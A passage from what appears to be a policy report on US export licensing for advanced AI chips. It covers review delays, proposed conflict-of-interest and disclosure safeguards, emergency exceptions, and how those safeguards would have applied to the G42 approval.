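Exporters' first objection to more review is that licensing is already too slow. In a CSIS survey of exporters between January and March 2026, 56% of those who answered said their reviews took more than 180 days on average, and a third reported 300 days or more. Only 22% reported an average within the 90-day limit. More than half said they had lost business because of delays. Firms that mainly exported to China reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others.

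Only 31 firms gave substantive answers to the CSIS survey, and they came through three trade associations whose members want faster licensing. Nearly all were large, and about two thirds made semiconductors. CSIS warns that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Even if the 31 firms had been a random sample, the 56% figure would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The US-China Business Council's July 2026 survey had similar limits. It also had 31 respondents, 95% of whom named long reviews as a problem.

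Official figures also show that reviews have slowed, though by less. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that BIS's average review time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. That average covers all kinds of goods and destinations and probably excludes pending applications, so it may understate the delays chip exporters face.

These delays arose without the new safeguards. Exporters blame staff shortages and unexplained holds. Holds also create an opportunity for favoritism, since an official can help one company just by moving its file forward. Enforcing the deadlines would therefore reduce both delays and favoritism. CSIS proposes a public dashboard or quarterly report on waiting times, which would require no access to the contents of applications.

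New safeguards would add some delay and require more staff. A 30-day notice to Congress would lengthen the median China review by about 14%, and the Senate text doubles the notice period in summer. If the full package added five working days of staff time to each of 500 large or sensitive cases a year, BIS would need about 11 more staff, or 5% of the positions in its licensing division. Limiting the most demanding steps to those cases would leave most exporters unaffected.

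Strict conflict rules could also keep out people who understand chips, but officials can learn from industry without letting companies make the decisions. BIS has six technical advisory committees for this purpose, though Zheng reports that the agency has cut most of its meetings with them since 2025. Restoring the meetings would let officials get expertise openly from several competing companies, which is safer than relying on one official's former colleagues.

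Secrecy justifies keeping intelligence out of public reports, but not withholding it from cleared auditors and committees. Congress already uses classified information to review arms sales. But officials may use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts, as the State Department did in 2020 when it redacted the early dates from the account of the emergency arms sales. Having a neutral body decide on redactions, or setting a date when they expire, would limit this.

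Governments sometimes have to act fast. The arms sales law has an exception for emergencies, but in 2019 staff proposed using it weeks before anyone declared an emergency. Khawam argues that no plausible emergency would require sending top AI chips to China, Russia or Iran. An ally at war could have a real need for them. An emergency license for an ally could cover a small number of chips and expire after 90 days, so a larger sale would still have to pass the normal review. Emergency exceptions are less necessary for model access, because a developer can grant or withdraw access in a day.

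### The package applied to G42

The table shows how the safeguards would have applied to the Commerce Department's November 2025 approval of chips for G42 if all of them had been in force when Trump took office. When the department approved the chips, the public did not yet know of Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty.

| Safeguard | What it would probably have changed | What it would have missed |
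|---|---|---|
| Divestment and recusal | Trump would have had to sell his share of World Liberty, and Witkoff and Sacks would have stayed out of the talks until they sold theirs | Adult children's shares, unless the law covers them |
| Sworn disclosure | Defense and Energy reviewers would have learned of Tahnoon's stake in 2025, not from the press in 2026 | The stake itself, if only the American seller had to sign |
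| Written assessment | The file would show whether staff objected | Nothing, if staff supported the sale |
| Notice to Congress | Committees would have seen the application before approval | The whole sale, under the AI OVERWATCH Act's list of countries |
| Automatic audit | Investigators would have started because of the disclosed stake | Nothing, unless someone blocked their access |
| Cooling-off period | Nothing, since no known job offer was involved | Family business |

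The Commerce Department might well have approved the sale anyway, as it did for the Saudi company Humain. But reviewers would have known about the stake when they judged the buyer, and an auditor could have compared G42's terms with those of other Emirati applicants. Instead, Democrats had to ask Commerce's inspector general to investigate, and the inspector general has not yet published any findings. One of the Democrats, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, plans to open her own investigation when she chairs the House subcommittee that oversees export controls, according to her office's *Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal* (2026).

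In July 2026 the administration named G42 in a general rule, which would also have let it avoid most of the package. Under that rule, there was no application to attach a disclosure to, no license to report to Congress and no individual decision to publish. To cover such cases, the safeguards would have to apply to any government action that names a company, whatever the action's legal form.
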